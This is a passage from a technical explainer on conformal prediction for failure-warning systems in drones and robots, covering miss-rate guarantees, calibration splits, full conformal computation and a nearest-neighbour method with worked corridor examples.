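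Sharing a threshold makes misses correlated even when the failures are independent. Suppose there are 30 recorded failures and two new ones, and the threshold is the highest recorded score. The system misses both new failures only if they have the two highest scores of all 32, which has probability 2/(32 × 31), or 0.2%. If the misses were independent, at 3.2% each, the probability would be 0.1%. After one miss, the chance of missing the next failure rises from 3.2% to 2/32, or 6.3%, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold is too low.

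Failures can also be correlated because they happen in the same place or at the same time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their guarantee less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. Suppose a system misses every failure in one out of 20 snowstorms and catches every failure in the rest. If all the storms cause about the same number of failures, the miss rate is 5%, but the company would see no misses for a long time and then dozens in one night. Luo and colleagues suggest that insurance could cover some of this risk.

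They argue that the marginal guarantee is still useful here because its assumptions are weaker. Several moments from one drive are not independent of each other, but each can individually be exchangeable with calibration cases from other drives. The 59-failure bound also holds under this kind of correlation. It requires the 59 recorded failures to be independent and each new failure to come from the same distribution, independently of those 59, but the new failures may depend on one another. The bound limits the chance of a miss on each new failure, but misses can still occur together. The PAC guarantee that Luo and colleagues describe also assumes that new failures are independent of each other, so it doesn't cover the snowstorm.

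The Lyft experiment could not have detected clustering, although they cite the low variance of its miss rate over random splits as evidence that clustering is not a practical problem. They kept only one trajectory per scene, which removed the correlation within scenes, and shuffling spread any remaining similar cases at random between the calibration and test sets. With about 50 unsafe cases in each set and no ties, random splitting alone produces variances of roughly 0.0015 to 0.004 for ε between 2% and 10%, whatever the data. The reported variances, 0.00096 to 0.0024, are somewhat lower, perhaps because the sets were larger. Testing for clustering would require several failures from the same scene or the same storm.

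### Failure types that are always missed

A miss rate is also an average over kinds of failure. Suppose that in 96% of a drone's failures it drifts sideways, which lowers the score, and in the other 4% the camera freezes on a picture of normal flight, which keeps the score high. A system that catches every drift and misses every frozen camera has a miss rate of 4%, so it satisfies a 5% bound, and with enough data it does so with high confidence.

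Vovk found this kind of imbalance in a collection of 4,601 emails. He calibrated a classifier on 999 of them for an overall error rate of 5% and repeated the experiment with eight random splits. The error rate averaged 3.6% on ordinary email and 9.1% on spam. When he calibrated the two classes separately, the averages were 5.10% and 5.15%. A warning system that calibrates only on failures already separates failures from safe runs, but its miss rate can still differ between kinds of failure. In Vovk's first test, the error rate also depended on the number of dollar signs in a message. It was 6.7% for messages with few and 2.9% for messages with many.

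The overall miss rate limits the share of failures that can belong to a type the system often misses. If a system misses at most 5% of failures, a type that it always misses can make up at most 5% of them. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves a general version. Applied to warnings, it implies that if the overall miss rate is at most ε, conditions with a miss rate above *a* can account for at most a fraction ε/*a* of failures. At ε = 5%, at most a tenth of failures can occur in conditions where the system misses more than half. This limit may not be reassuring if that tenth includes the worst accidents.

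The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) does for classes. If the system can observe the group beforehand, for example whether it is raining, it can switch to that group's threshold. It usually can't determine beforehand which type of failure is coming, but it can use the highest of the thresholds for the different types. Every type then has a miss rate of at most ε, but the system raises more false alarms.

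At ε = 5%, each group needs 19 failures of its own for the marginal guarantee, or 59 for 95% confidence. If frozen cameras cause 4% of failures, an engineer has to record about 475 failures to get 19 frozen-camera failures, or 1,475 to get 59. With fewer than 19, the system alerts all the time. A bound that holds for five types at once with 95% confidence needs more, because the chances of a bad calibration add up. Allowing each type a 1% chance of a bad calibration requires 90 failures per type, or 450 in total if all types are equally common. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 examples.

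Groups such as rain, darkness and motorways may also overlap. Duchi analyses thresholds that vary with d features of the situation. He shows that coverage for a group that makes up a fraction p of the cases falls short of the target by an amount on the order of √(ε(1−ε) d ln N / (pN)). A rare group thus has an effective sample size of pN, even if the method fits all groups together. None of these methods protects against a type of failure that nobody has defined or recorded.

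### Why no guarantee can hold at every state

Shrinking the groups to single states would guarantee that, whenever a failure occurs at a given state, the system has alerted with probability at least 1−ε. Without assumptions about the data, only a nearly useless system can satisfy this guarantee. Vovk proves a version of this result, which Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman published in the same year. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews this line of work.

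The proof starts by supposing that, at the states in some region, the system stays silent with probability greater than ε, with the probability taken over the calibration data. We can shrink this region until the N calibration records almost certainly contain no state from it. Now consider a second world, identical except that every visit to the region ends in failure. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the system stays silent just as often in the second. Every silence in the region is a miss there, so the miss rate exceeds ε. Since the guarantee has to hold in every possible world, the system must alert with probability at least 1−ε at almost every state.

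That includes the safe states, so for ε = 5% the false alarm rate is at least 95%. A device that ignores the machine and alerts at random 95% of the time does equally well. Vovk uses a random predictor like this to show that his result can't be improved.

The argument applies when each individual state has probability zero, as with exact positions and speeds. If a machine has a few discrete states that keep recurring, a designer can calibrate each one separately. For continuous states, the designer can assume that nearby states have similar miss rates, or accept a guarantee that becomes accurate only as the data grow. Otherwise, the bound has to apply to groups large enough to contain recorded failures.

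### Failures of different severity

A miss rate counts a scratched propeller and a destroyed drone as one miss each. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces the count with a loss, which can take any value up to a fixed maximum. For a warning system, let each failure have a severity between 0 and 1. Its loss is its severity if the system gives no alert and 0 if it does. The user chooses a limit α on the average loss, and the threshold r is the lowest value that satisfies

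(total severity of recorded failures with scores above r + 1) / (N+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss from the next failure is then at most α. If every severity is 1, this is the same rule as before, with α in place of ε.

With 39 recorded failures and α = 5%, the total severity above the threshold can be at most 1. The engineer can leave one destroyed drone with a severity of 1 above it, or ten scratched propellers with a severity of 0.1 each. Leaving the ten propellers may lower the threshold considerably and prevent many false alarms, but the guarantee no longer limits how often the system misses a failure. The guarantee also depends on the severity scale, which someone has to choose.

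The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new failure, whose severity is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If the new failure were already in the data, its true severity would replace the 1, and the resulting threshold would be the same or lower. At that threshold, the average loss over all N+1 failures is at most α, and by exchangeability so is the expected loss of the new one. Raising the threshold to r can only reduce the loss or leave it unchanged, because it only adds alerts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates these steps and shows that the last step depends on the loss never increasing as the threshold rises.

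A loss that also counts false alarms breaks this condition, because a higher threshold prevents damage but causes more false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* gives a counterexample in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method still controls such losses approximately if the system chooses from a limited list of thresholds and has enough calibration data for a list of that length.

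Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee, so the system actually built may have an expected loss above α. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced a high-confidence counterpart, Learn then Test, in 2021. The engineer lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its expected loss is above α. A correction for multiple tests ensures that the chance of wrongly accepting even one threshold is at most δ. The engineer can choose any threshold that passes, for example the one with the fewest false alarms. The method requires independent calibration data, but the loss may vary with the threshold in any way.

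When the loss counts misses, raising the threshold never increases the loss. The engineer can then test the candidates from the highest down and stop at the first one that does not pass, with no further correction. A threshold with no misses among N recorded failures passes if (1−ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which again requires 59 failures for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence. A threshold with one miss requires 93 recorded failures.

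## Why calibration usually needs held-out data

The ranking argument assumes that the engineer fixed the score without using the recorded failures. This is hard with only 25 or 45 failures, because the detector also needs examples of failure to train on. If the engineer trains the detector on all the failures and then calibrates it on the same ones, the miss-rate bound no longer holds, and with some detectors the system misses almost every failure.

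### Calibrating on the training failures

Suppose a detector scores each state by its distance to the nearest of 25 recorded failures. For ε = 10%, the rule sets the threshold at the 24th lowest score among those same failures. But each recorded failure is its own nearest match, at distance 0, so all 25 scores and the threshold are 0. The system then alerts only when a new state exactly matches a recorded failure, which almost never happens with positions, speeds or camera images, so its miss rate is close to 100%.

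The bound assumes that the new failure is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the order, but here it takes the last place almost every time.

Other detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. Training adjusts a detector to give low scores to the failures in its training data. New failures tend to score higher because the detector wasn't trained on them, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain for prediction models in general. A threshold set from the training failures is therefore too low, and the system misses more failures than the user allowed.

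The size of this shortfall depends on how closely the detector can fit individual examples. A very rigid detector might measure only how far a drone's height is from the average height in the 25 recorded failures. Each recorded failure pulls that average slightly towards itself, so they typically lie about 4% closer to it than new failures do. If the heights follow a bell curve, this raises the miss rate by only about one percentage point.

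A linear model with 100 coefficients can pass exactly through 100 data points, leaving training errors of zero. In *Approximating full conformal prediction*, Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) simulated linear data with 100 points and between 20 and 100 input variables. They used the training errors to set the width of prediction intervals, aiming for 90% coverage. As the number of variables approached 100, coverage fell far below the target.

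### Splitting the failures

Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by training the detector on some of the failures and calibrating it on the rest. The scoring formula is fixed after training, and neither the calibration failures nor the next failure influenced it. The next failure's score is therefore again equally likely to have any rank among the calibration failures' scores.

The training data can come from anywhere, such as an old simulator or a different drone. Angelopoulos and colleagues require only that the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable given the training data. Unsuitable training data leads to more false alarms but doesn't affect the bound on the miss rate.

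Training on safe runs also leaves every error state available for calibration. Feldman and colleagues used safe flights to learn a compressed description of the camera images. In a test with a simulated drone among obstacles, they trained the whole detector on safe runs, using a score that treats states far from all recorded safe states as likely failures. The detector performed poorly, because a flight from a new starting point can be far from every recorded flight without being in danger. At least in that test, the detector needed examples of failure to perform well.

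Every failure that goes into training is lost to calibration. Feldman and colleagues faced this choice when they compared their method with standard classifiers such as random forests and neural networks. They had 25 failures, and they used 15 to train each classifier and 10 to calibrate it. The classifier then has only 15 examples of failure to learn from, and the smallest miss rate that the threshold can enforce rises from 1/26 to 1/11. Other divisions give:

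| Failures for training | Failures for calibration | Smallest enforceable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 15 | 6.3% |
| 15 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 16.7% |

An engineer who wants a 5% bound would have to train the detector on six failures.

The threshold can also be set only in coarse steps above this minimum. Without ties, 10 calibration failures allow average miss rates of 9.1%, 18.2%, 27.3% and so on. A user who asks for 15% gets 9.1%, with more false alarms than a 15% miss rate would require. With 25 calibration failures, the same request gives 11.5%.

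A small calibration set also makes the installed system's miss rate less predictable. For ε = 10%, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, and the true miss rate exceeds 20% with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If all 25 failures were available for calibration, that probability would be 2.7%.

The loss from training on less data varies with the model and the problem. Lei (2017), in *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy*, measured it for prediction intervals, where a wider interval corresponds to a larger failure region. He simulated data sets of 100 points and compared splitting with full conformal prediction, which uses every point for both training and calibration. Both methods covered about the intended 90% of new points. The split intervals were 7% wider when the data followed a simple linear model, 15% wider with correlated inputs and extreme noise,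 and 22% wider when the true relationship was curved. Lei also points out that splitting adds randomness, so two engineers with the same failures and software can get different alarms because they divided the data differently.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting keeps the old and new failures comparable by excluding both from training. Full conformal prediction includes both. For each new state x, the system proceeds as if x were a failure:

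1. Add x to the N recorded failures, which makes N+1 states.
2. Score each of the N+1 states against the other N, using a rule that ignores the order of those N.
3. Alert if the score of x is at or below the k-th lowest of the other N scores, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ as before.

In an invented example, the annotator stopped four flights when the drone was 1.0, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.0 metres to the right of the gate's centre. Each state's score is its distance to the nearest other state. With ε = 20%, k is 4, so the system alerts if the new state's score is no higher than the highest score among the other four.

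| State | Score when the new state is at 2.4 m | Score when the new state is at 5.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at 1.0 m | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Failure at 1.4 m | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Failure at 2.1 m | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Failure at 3.0 m | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| New state | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Result | alert, since 0.3 ≤ 0.6 | no alert, since 2.0 > 0.9 |

The scores of the old failures depend on the new state. A new state at 2.4 metres becomes the nearest neighbour of the failure at 3.0 metres and lowers that failure's score from 0.9 to 0.6, so the threshold differs between the two columns.

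To prove the bound, suppose that x is the next failure. The N+1 states are then exchangeable. Each state's score depends only on that state and the unordered collection of the others, so shuffling the states shuffles the scores in the same way. The N+1 scores are therefore exchangeable too, and the ranking argument applies as it does to a score fixed in advance, so the system alerts on the new failure with probability at least 1 − ε. If x is not a failure, the system has computed its scores from a false assumption, but this doesn't affect the bound, which covers only failures.

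The argument requires the rule in step 2 to ignore the order of the states. If a neural network processes the failures in the order they were recorded, with the new state last, the new state's score may differ systematically from the rest. Processing all the states in random order avoids this, since the theory also covers scores that involve chance, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues note. Split conformal prediction meets the requirement because its score for each state doesn't depend on the other states. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore treat it as a special case of the full method.

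They also describe a slightly different form of the full method, which trains one model on all N+1 states and then scores every state with it. The bound still holds because the new state is in the training data just as the old ones are. But scoring states the model was trained on can make the alarm useless. If the score is the distance to the nearest stored state, and each state counts as its own neighbour, all N+1 scores are 0 and the system always alerts, whereas calibrating the same detector on its training failures produced an alarm that almost never sounded.

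This guarantee is still marginal. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) shows that full conformal prediction also reaches its target for individual data sets if the score is stable and the sample is large, but 25 failures are not a large sample.

### The computing cost

Step 2 requires a separate model for each of the N+1 states, because each one has a different set of "others". With 25 failures, every new state requires 26 model fits. If one fit takes a second and the drone checks its state 20 times a second, the system must do 26 seconds of computing every 0.05 seconds. The single-model form reduces this to one second, which is still 20 times too slow. Feldman and colleagues call the full method intractable for random forests, support vector machines and neural networks.

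Ordinary prediction takes even more computation, because the method has to refit the model for every value the unknown quantity might take. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) describes this as computationally prohibitive even for moderately sized data sets, except with a few special models. A warning system observes the whole state, so at each step it has to check only one hypothesis, that this state is a failure.

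An engineer might want to inspect the whole failure region before take-off, or give it to a path planner as an obstacle to avoid. This takes much more computation, because the region C(ε) is defined only implicitly, and the system has to run the whole calculation for each state to find out whether it lies inside. In Feldman and colleagues' obstacle test, the drone's state has nine dimensions covering position, orientation and velocity. A grid with 10 values per dimension has a billion states, and checking them all with 25 failures would take 26 billion model fits.

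### Exact shortcuts for particular models

Some models can add one example and remove another with little computation. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) shows that with these models, the system can get exactly the same answer without refitting from scratch.

Their simplest case is a score that sums the distances to the k nearest examples (this k is unrelated to the place in the ranking). Before the flight, the engineer computes this sum for each recorded failure and stores it with the largest distance in the sum. When a new state arrives, the system measures its distance to each recorded failure. If that distance is less than the failure's stored largest distance, it replaces the largest distance in the sum. Otherwise the sum stays the same. In the example above, k is 1 and the stored distance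 for the failure at 3.0 metres is 0.9. The new state at 2.4 metres is only 0.6 away, so 0.6 replaces 0.9.

The work for each new state now grows in proportion to the number of examples rather than its square. With 100,000 examples, the time for one prediction fell from about two hours to 0.63 seconds. With 25 failures, the system needs to compute only 25 distances, which is fast enough for almost any alarm. The threshold still changes with each new state, but Feldman and colleagues prove that a single precomputed threshold is enough for the nearest-neighbour distance.

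Kernel density estimation allows a similar shortcut. It places a small bump over each recorded failure and adds up the heights of the bumps at any state, so a high total means that the state resembles past failures. A new state adds one bump, so each stored total needs only one addition. In Cherubin and colleagues' timings with 100,000 examples, the shortcut took 0.46 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.31 for split conformal prediction.

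Density estimates can also give an explicit region. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes a "sandwich lemma", which shows that the exact region lies between two regions with fixed cut-offs. To get the outer region, the engineer takes the cut-off from the recorded totals and lowers it by one bump height. This region includes every state that the exact calculation would flag, because a new state's own bump raises its total by one bump height and cannot lower the totals of the recorded failures. The miss-rate bound therefore still holds, but the system gives extra alerts.

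With few failures, lowering the cut-off by one bump height can greatly increase the number of alerts. A failure with no close neighbours has a total of one bump height, its own. If the cut-off is set at that total, lowering it by one bump height brings it to about zero. With 25 failures and ε = 10%, two isolated failures are enough to make the system alert everywhere.

Linear models have shortcuts for refitting because their solutions change in a simple way when the data change. For ordinary linear regression with few variables, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) points to the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the solution for one added data point without solving all the equations again.

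Lei's method handles the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It finds every value y of the unknown quantity that belongs in the prediction set for a given input. It starts with a single fit to the recorded data, which stays the same if a new point lies exactly on the model's prediction. As y moves away from that prediction, the coefficients change linearly until one reaches zero or a zero coefficient becomes nonzero, and then their slopes change. Between these changes in slope, all the errors are linear in y, so the method can solve simple equations to find the values of y at which the ranking of the errors changes.

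The method requires that the active input variables are not redundant and that only one coefficient enters or leaves at a time. Both conditions almost always hold for continuous data. In Lei's simulations with 100 data points and 10 variables, the method took 0.045 seconds per data set of 100 predictions, while trying a grid of values took 32 seconds. With 200 points and 500 variables, the times were 7.8 and 94 seconds.

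This solves only part of the problem for a warning system. The method varies one quantity and holds the inputs fixed, so it traces a single line through the failure region. The drone's next state generally has different inputs, so the calculation has to start again from the stored fit.

Cherubin and colleagues achieved a much smaller speedup for the more flexible detectors. For a random forest with 46,415 examples, their method cut the time per prediction from 82 hours to 43, and its results can differ from those of the standard version. They expect boosting and models trained by gradient descent, including most neural networks, to be particularly hard to speed up. In these methods, the effect of each example depends on the ones before it, so removing one means recalculating the effects of all later ones.

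Approximations exist for such models, but they need their own assumptions. *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) shows that a single fit can closely approximate the full method if adding one data point barely changes the fitted model. A flexible detector with 25 failures is about the least likely case to meet this condition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues simulated an approximation that trains the model once and then adjusts it for the new point with a single step of gradient descent. Its coverage also fell far below 90% as the number of variables approached the number of data points. They propose a correction that pairs the new point with each old point and treats the two alike. A form of cross-conformal prediction is a special case of this correction. The correction needs no stability assumption, but it guarantees a miss rate of at most 2ε rather than ε, and it generally multiplies the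 approximation's computation by the number of data points.

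## Nearest-neighbour warnings calibrated on the same failures

Full conformal prediction uses every failure for both training and calibration, but it must compute a new threshold for each state. Feldman and colleagues found a detector that needs only one threshold, computed before take-off. The detector measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded error state. The engineer can calibrate it on those same error states, and the bound on the miss rate still holds.

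### The method

1. For each of the N recorded error states, find the distance to the nearest *other* recorded error state.
2. Sort these N distances and set r to the k-th lowest, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ as before.
3. In flight, alert whenever the current state is within r of any recorded error state.

Writing x₁, …, x_N for the error states and d for the distance, step 1 computes

αᵢ = the smallest d(xⱼ, xᵢ) over all j other than i,

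and r is the k-th lowest of the α's. The word "other" matters because each failure's nearest match would otherwise be itself, at distance 0.

With 25 failures, the engineer computes 300 distances before the flight, and the system then compares each new state with only 25 stored ones.

The "distance" can be any measure of how different two states are. Feldman and colleagues allow it to be negative, and the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. The choice of distance affects false alarms but not the guarantee on the miss rate. In their obstacle test, a single distance combined the drone's position, orientation and velocity, so measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would have changed which states counted as close.

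### Nine failures on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, its state is its position in metres, and an annotator has stopped nine runs:

| Error state | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest other | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |

In order, the distances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 7. For ε = 20%, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so r is 1.5 metres. The system alerts within 1.5 metres of any recorded failure, and the overlapping stretches merge into three intervals:

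[−1.5, 4.5], [8.5, 14.5] and [18.5, 21.5].

For ε = 10%, k is 9 and r jumps to 7 metres. The intervals then merge into [−7, 27], so the system alerts along the whole stretch of corridor where failures occurred, including the gaps between them.

Halving the permitted miss rate more than doubles the length of the failure region, from 15 to 34 metres, because of the isolated failure at 20. That failure is 7 metres from the nearest other one, and with so few data the warning radius must be large enough to catch a next failure that is just as isolated. This larger radius applies around every failure, including those in tight clusters.

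### Why one threshold is enough

Feldman and colleagues state in Theorem V.1 that this method catches the next failure with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove it by comparing the method with full conformal prediction, which is known to meet the bound.

*Step 1: a new state can only lower the recorded scores.* In the full method, the new state x joins the data, and each recorded failure looks for its nearest neighbour again with x among the candidates. If x is farther away than the current nearest neighbour, nothing changes. If x is closer, the score drops to the distance from x. The new score of failure i is therefore

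sᵢ = min(αᵢ, d(x, xᵢ)) ≤ αᵢ.

*Step 2: the full method's threshold is at most r.* Since r is the k-th lowest α, at least k of the α's are at or below r. Each matching s is no higher than its α, so at least k of the s's are also at or below r. The k-th lowest s is therefore at most r.

*Step 3: the precomputed threshold keeps every alert from the full method.* If the full method alerts, the score of x is at or below that method's threshold, so it is also at or below r. The simpler system therefore alerts too.

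*Step 4.* The full method alerts on a new failure with probability at least k/(N+1), which is at least 1 − ε. The simpler system alerts at least as often, so the same bound holds for it.

The theorem assumes independent error states, but exchangeability is enough for the argument to hold. The same argument also covers the rule for a score fixed in advance. If d(xⱼ, x) depends only on x, each αᵢ is the fixed score of xᵢ, and the method becomes split conformal prediction.

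In the corridor, a new state at 17 metres gives the failure at 20 metres a neighbour 3 metres away. That failure's score drops from 7 to 3, and the full method's threshold at ε = 10% drops with it. The new state is 3 metres from its nearest failure, so it still triggers an alert.

The two methods always give the same alerts when distance is the same in both directions. The new state's score is the distance from x to the nearest failure, so it is never greater than the distance from x to xᵢ. It is therefore at or below sᵢ, the smaller of that distance and αᵢ, exactly when it is at or below αᵢ. This means both methods count the same number of recorded scores at or above the new one, and that number decides whether there is an alert. The engineer gets the same alerts as the full conformal method without the computation it requires.

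### How far coverage can exceed the target

Theorem V.3 bounds the coverage from above. If distance is the same in both directions and no two pairs of states are exactly the same distance apart,

Pr(the next error state lies in C(ε)) ≤ 1 − ε + 2/(N+1).

For a score fixed in advance and without ties, the last term is 1/(N+1). The extra 1/(N+1) here comes from failures that are each other's nearest neighbours, such as those at 2.5 and 3 metres, which always have the same score. No third failure can share that score unless another pair of states is the same distance apart. With at most two equal scores, the earlier bound for ties gives a coverage of at most (k+1)/(N+1), and rounding k up accounts for the other 1/(N+1).

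Coverage sometimes reaches the upper bound of (k+1)/(N+1). The two closest failures in any data set share the lowest score, so if k is 1, the threshold equals both the lowest and second-lowest scores, and the coverage is 2/(N+1). Practical systems use values of k close to N, where the extra coverage requires two of the most isolated states to be each other's nearest neighbours. Rounded data, such as the corridor positions, can have more ties, which can push coverage above the upper bound, but the lower bound still holds.

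### The shape of the failure region

A state is within r of its nearest recorded failure exactly when it is within r of at least one recorded failure. The failure region is therefore the union of N neighbourhoods of radius r, one around each recorded failure (Theorem V.2). With straight-line distance, these neighbourhoods are intervals on a line, discs in a plane and balls in three or more dimensions. An engineer can draw the region or pass it to a path planner without checking a grid of states.

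Feldman and colleagues also used this geometry to simplify a map. A simulator represented the room as a cloud of points, with perhaps several thousand of them near the drone. They picked 200 nearby points at random, put a ball around each, and used Theorem V.1 to choose a radius at which the balls would contain 95% of the nearby points on average. If there are 4,000 nearby points, the balls have to contain 3,800. The 200 centres are inside automatically, so the balls have to contain 3,600 of the 3,800 points that weren't picked. They can miss the other 200, so ε is 200/3,800, or about 5.3%. The random selection makes the points exchangeable, so the theorem applies even though nothing has failed.

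### Adding safe states to the score

A state can be close to a past failure and even closer to many safe states. The nearest-failure distance ignores the safe states, so Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest one. Writing y₁, …, y_M for the recorded safe states, the new score is

s(x) = minᵢ d(xᵢ, x) − minⱼ d(yⱼ, x).

It is low when x is close to a failure and far from every safe state.

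This no longer looks like a nearest-neighbour distance, but a change of measure turns it back into one. The second term depends only on x and the stored safe states, so it is the same whichever failure we compare x with. Subtracting it from every distance gives

d̃(xᵢ, x) = d(xᵢ, x) − minⱼ d(yⱼ, x).

Subtracting the same amount from every distance doesn't change which failure is nearest, so s(x) is the smallest d̃(xᵢ, x). Theorem V.1 holds for any measure, so the miss-rate bound still applies with d̃. To calibrate the system, the engineer takes each failure's distance to the nearest other failure, subtracts its distance to the nearest safe state, and sets r to the k-th lowest result.

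The engineer has to choose the safe states without looking at the recorded failures. If someone deletes every safe state close to a recorded failure because it looks like a labelling error, the recorded failures' scores fall, and so does r. Nobody has deleted the safe states around the next failure in the same way, so the system is more likely to miss it. Taking safe states from separate, successful runs avoids this problem.

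To see the effect of safe states in the corridor, suppose there are two, at 6 and 16 metres, and use squared distances:

| Failure | Nearest other failure, squared | Nearest safe state, squared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | −35 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | −24 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 | −12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 9 | −8.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 16 | −15 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 25 | −24.75 |
| 11.5 | 0.25 | 20.25 | −20 |
| 13 | 2.25 | 9 | −6.75 |
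| 20 | 49 | 16 | 33 |

For ε = 20%, the threshold is the eighth lowest score, −6.75. The system now alerts at every position up to 3.4 metres, from 8.8 to 13.4, and from 18.8 onwards. Every alert boundary next to a safe state has moved away from that state. At 14 metres, for example, the earlier system alerts because a failure occurred 1 metre away, but the new one does not because there is a safe state 2 metres away.

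However, the region now extends without limit at the outer ends. There are no safe states beyond 0 or 20 metres, so the system treats everything there as closer to failure than to safety. Safe data also can't compensate for an isolated failure. For ε = 10%, the threshold is 33, the score of the failure at 20, so the system alerts everywhere, even at the recorded safe states.

### Why squared distances give flat walls

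With squared straight-line distances, a state x belongs to the neighbourhood of failure xᵢ if, for every safe state yⱼ,

‖xᵢ − x‖² − ‖yⱼ − x‖² ≤ r.

When we expand the squares, ‖x‖² appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is linear in x:

2(yⱼ − xᵢ)·x ≤ r + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖².

This describes all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from the failure to the safe state. Each safe state gives one boundary, and the states on the correct side of all M boundaries form a polyhedron, which may be unbounded. The failure region is the union of N such polyhedra, one per failure.

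If r is 0, each wall is halfway between the failure and the safe state, and the system alerts when the nearest recorded state is a failure. A positive r moves the wall towards the safe state by r divided by twice the distance between the two states, and a negative r moves it towards the failure.

Squaring the distances preserves their order, so it doesn't affect the version that uses failures alone. But it can change the order of *differences* between distances, so the version with safe states gives a different region, with curved walls, if the distances aren't squared.

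Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes an older score that divides the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest example with a different label, instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio would also keep the miss-rate guarantee here, since dividing every distance by the same positive number doesn't change which failure is nearest. Feldman and colleagues note that the ratio would lose the convenient geometry.

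They also give a statistical reason for subtracting squared distances. If we knew how densely failures and safe states occur around x, we could use a *likelihood ratio test*, which alerts when the density of failures is high enough relative to the density of safe states. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, this one catches the most failures. Both densities are unknown, but an engineer can estimate them with kernel density estimation, which adds up narrow bell-shaped bumps centred on the recorded states. When the bumps are very narrow, or x is very close to a recorded state, the nearest bump dominates the sum. The logarithm of the estimated density is then roughly minus a constant times the squared distance to the nearest recorded state, so the logarithm of the ratio becomes a difference of squared distances. This argument motivates the score but doesn't prove that it works well,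 because a density estimate from 25 failures in nine dimensions is very rough.

### Extra alerts when distance depends on direction

Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state makes the measure asymmetric, because the amount subtracted depends on which of the two states we are scoring. The precomputed threshold can then give alerts that the full conformal method would not.

In the corridor, with safe states at 6 and 16 and ε = 20%, a new state at 13.3 metres has a score of 0.09 − 7.29 = −7.2, which is below the precomputed threshold of −6.75, so the system alerts. In the full method, the new state becomes the nearest neighbour of the failure at 13 and lowers that failure's score from −6.75 to −8.91. The eighth lowest score is then −8.75, so the full method doesn't alert. Extra alerts like this one can add false alarms but can't raise the miss rate.

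In Theorem V.4, Feldman and colleagues limit the extra coverage for asymmetric measures without ties:

Pr(the next error state lies in C(ε)) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(N+1) + 1/N.

The first three terms are the usual limit for full conformal prediction without ties. The 1/N term is the paper's figure for the chance that the new state lowers the k-th lowest recorded score. The two methods can disagree only if this happens.

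Their derivation of the 1/N has a gap. It treats every distance to the highest-scoring recorded failures, including those from the new state, as equally likely to be the shortest. But these failures have high scores because their distances to the other recorded failures are long, so the new state is more likely than any of them to be the closest. With two recorded failures and independent, uniformly random distances, the new state lowers the higher score with probability 2/3, whereas the proof gives 1/2. The upper bound for asymmetric measures therefore lacks a valid proof. The guarantee on the miss rate and the upper bound for symmetric distances don't depend on this step.

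In a simulation, Feldman and colleagues drew 30 failures and 100 safe states from fixed distributions, built the failure region for ε = 10%, and measured its coverage on 1,000 new failures. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh data, with and without the safe states in the score. In both cases, the average coverage lay between 90% and the relevant upper bound of about 96.5%.

Feldman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 60 and 120 failures, for which the upper bounds fall to about 93.3% and 91.7%. The distribution of coverage moved towards 90%, as the bounds suggest. The coverage of individual regions varied around the average, and they describe it as generally close to the target. But none of their theorems limits this variation, and simulating one pair of distributions can't show how large it would be for others.

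### Other detectors with a precomputed threshold

The proof of the miss-rate bound uses only two properties of the nearest-neighbour score. The score ignores the order of the recorded failures, as full conformal prediction always requires, and adding a data point never raises another point's score. Any detector whose score has both properties should therefore allow a precomputed threshold. This is an inference from the proof, since Feldman and colleagues state the result only for nearest-neighbour scores.

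The distance to the second-nearest, third-nearest or any later failure qualifies, because a new data point can shorten that distance but can't lengthen it. In the corridor without safe states, the nine second-nearest distances are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 8.5. For ε = 20%, r is the eighth lowest, 2.5 metres, and the system alerts wherever at least two past failures lie within that distance. The failure region is [−1.5, 5] and [8.5, 14], which is 12 metres in total instead of 15. The isolated failure at 20 no longer has its own alarm zone, so a single mistaken label does less damage, but the system would miss a repeat of that failure if it was real.

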